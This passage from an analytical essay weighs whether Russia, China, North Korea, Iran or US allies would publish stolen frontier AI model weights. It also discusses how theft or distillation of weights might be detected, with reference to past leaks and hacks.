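Investigators would have a better chance if the company merely retrained the stolen weights. When the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026, people discovered from its configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Rakuten was free to use DeepSeek's model, but a careless thief could leave the same kind of trace. Statistical patterns in the weights can also suggest copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between such patterns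 in Huawei's Pangu Pro and those in an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying it, and the result was inconclusive.

Proving that a company had distilled a stolen model into a new one would be harder. A developer that saw its model's peculiar mistakes in a competitor's product could search its records for the millions of requests that ordinary distillation requires. Finding none would suggest theft but not prove it, because cloud companies also sell access to the developer's models and may not share their customers' requests. The best evidence would be a resemblance to a model that the developer had never let outsiders use. Ordinary distillation couldn't explain that, though a leak of the developer's training data might. Without such a resemblance, the case might depend on a defector or an intercepted message.

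Training and releasing such a model takes time and many chips. If it took three months, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months before anyone could download the student, which might still be worse than the original. China could accept these drawbacks. Russia would find it harder, partly because a Russian company's sudden jump to the frontier would arouse suspicion.

### Is Russia the likelier publisher?

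Russia looks more like the state with few chips, for which the earlier comparison slightly favoured publishing. Its AI companies sell mainly at home, so they have little foreign business to lose. They also build on other countries' work. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from Alibaba's Qwen. If Russia published an American model under a false name, Yandex could use it openly without revealing who had stolen it.

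Russia's main reason to publish would be political hostility to the United States rather than commercial gain. A free frontier model would embarrass the United States, make other countries less dependent on American companies, and weaken Washington's ability to reward friends with access. Washington has fewer economic penalties left to threaten because of the sanctions imposed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although it could respond in other ways, such as giving Ukraine more help.

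Russia also has the longest record of publishing stolen material, and it doesn't always hide its role. On 1 March 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state broadcaster RT, published a recording of German air force officers discussing how Ukraine might use Taurus missiles against the bridge to Crimea. The release showed Germany that its officers' calls weren't secure, so Russia gave up some chance of hearing more. This is modest evidence that Russia will sometimes sacrifice a secret source to cause a political row. But unlike a frontier model, the recording was of little further use to anyone. The only capability that Russia may have published is the NSA's hacking tools, and nobody has proved that it did.

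Russia could have a private use for the model despite having few chips. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer, which entered the world rankings in 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. At 25 chips per copy, it could hold about 60 copies of the trillion-weight model described at the start. That is far too few to compete with OpenAI for customers, but plenty for an intelligence service that wants to search for software flaws or write malicious code. A country at war might value these uses highly.

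The agency that stole the weights might also prefer secrecy. Copying a very large file from a frontier developer could require months of unnoticed access, which is more typical of Russia's SVR than of its GRU.

Trade with China may be Russia's best reason not to publish. Russia gets many of its electronics through China, and at the end of 2024 Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, to work more closely with China on AI. China has the chips and engineers to make much better use of stolen American weights than Russia could, so it might pay well for a private copy. The Chinese government might also resent a release that undercut its companies and helped criminals attack its networks.

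A deal could still fail. Russia would have to reveal to China that it had the weights, and if China had already stolen them, Russia would have little to sell. Russia would have the strongest reason to publish if it had no buyer and the Americans had discovered the theft while their lead was still large. Otherwise, secret use or trade would probably serve it better, even though it has more reason to publish than China does.

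### North Korea and Iran

North Korea has already given away a company's products to hurt it. In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures, which was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. They wiped the studio's computers and published internal emails and several films, some of them unreleased. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, and the United States imposed new sanctions two weeks later.

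Anyone who downloaded the leaked Sony films could use them without paying their owner, and the same would be true of published weights. But North Korea had no use for the films beyond leaking them, whereas it could use a frontier model to steal money, which has become a main purpose of its hacking. The FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. North Korea has very few advanced chips, but it could rent some abroad through front companies, or offer the weights to Russia or China. Because it is so short of foreign currency, it is more likely to try to sell the model than to publish it, unless it wanted to retaliate against an American company for insulting its leader.

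Iran has a stronger interest in disorder. It tried to leak Donald Trump's campaign documents in 2024, and security researchers have linked it to Moses Staff, a group that published Israeli companies' files in 2021 without seeking a ransom. A model that made it easier to attack American and Israeli companies could appeal to the people behind these operations.

But Iran would run a greater risk of attack than Russia or North Korea, which have nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 over its nuclear programme, and they might respond with force if it released a model that could help terrorists. Iran may also be less able to steal the weights, since a frontier developer should be much harder to hack than a political campaign. If Iran did publish a frontier model, it might well have received the weights from someone else.

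### American allies

American allies such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea have the least reason to publish. They might want a copy of an American model if the United States refused them access, and allies sometimes spy on each other. But a secret copy would meet that need, whereas publication would also give the model to their enemies. France would undercut Mistral, its own AI company, and all four would risk losing American intelligence or military help.

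US allies also have lawful alternatives to stolen weights. Japan's government has helped pay for models built on DeepSeek and Qwen, which Japanese companies can adapt. Chinese restrictions could cut off future versions, but an ally could then ask Washington for access to US models or invest in its own open models. An ally is more likely to leak weights by accident than to publish them deliberately. For example, Washington might give it a model for defence work, and someone there might copy the file.
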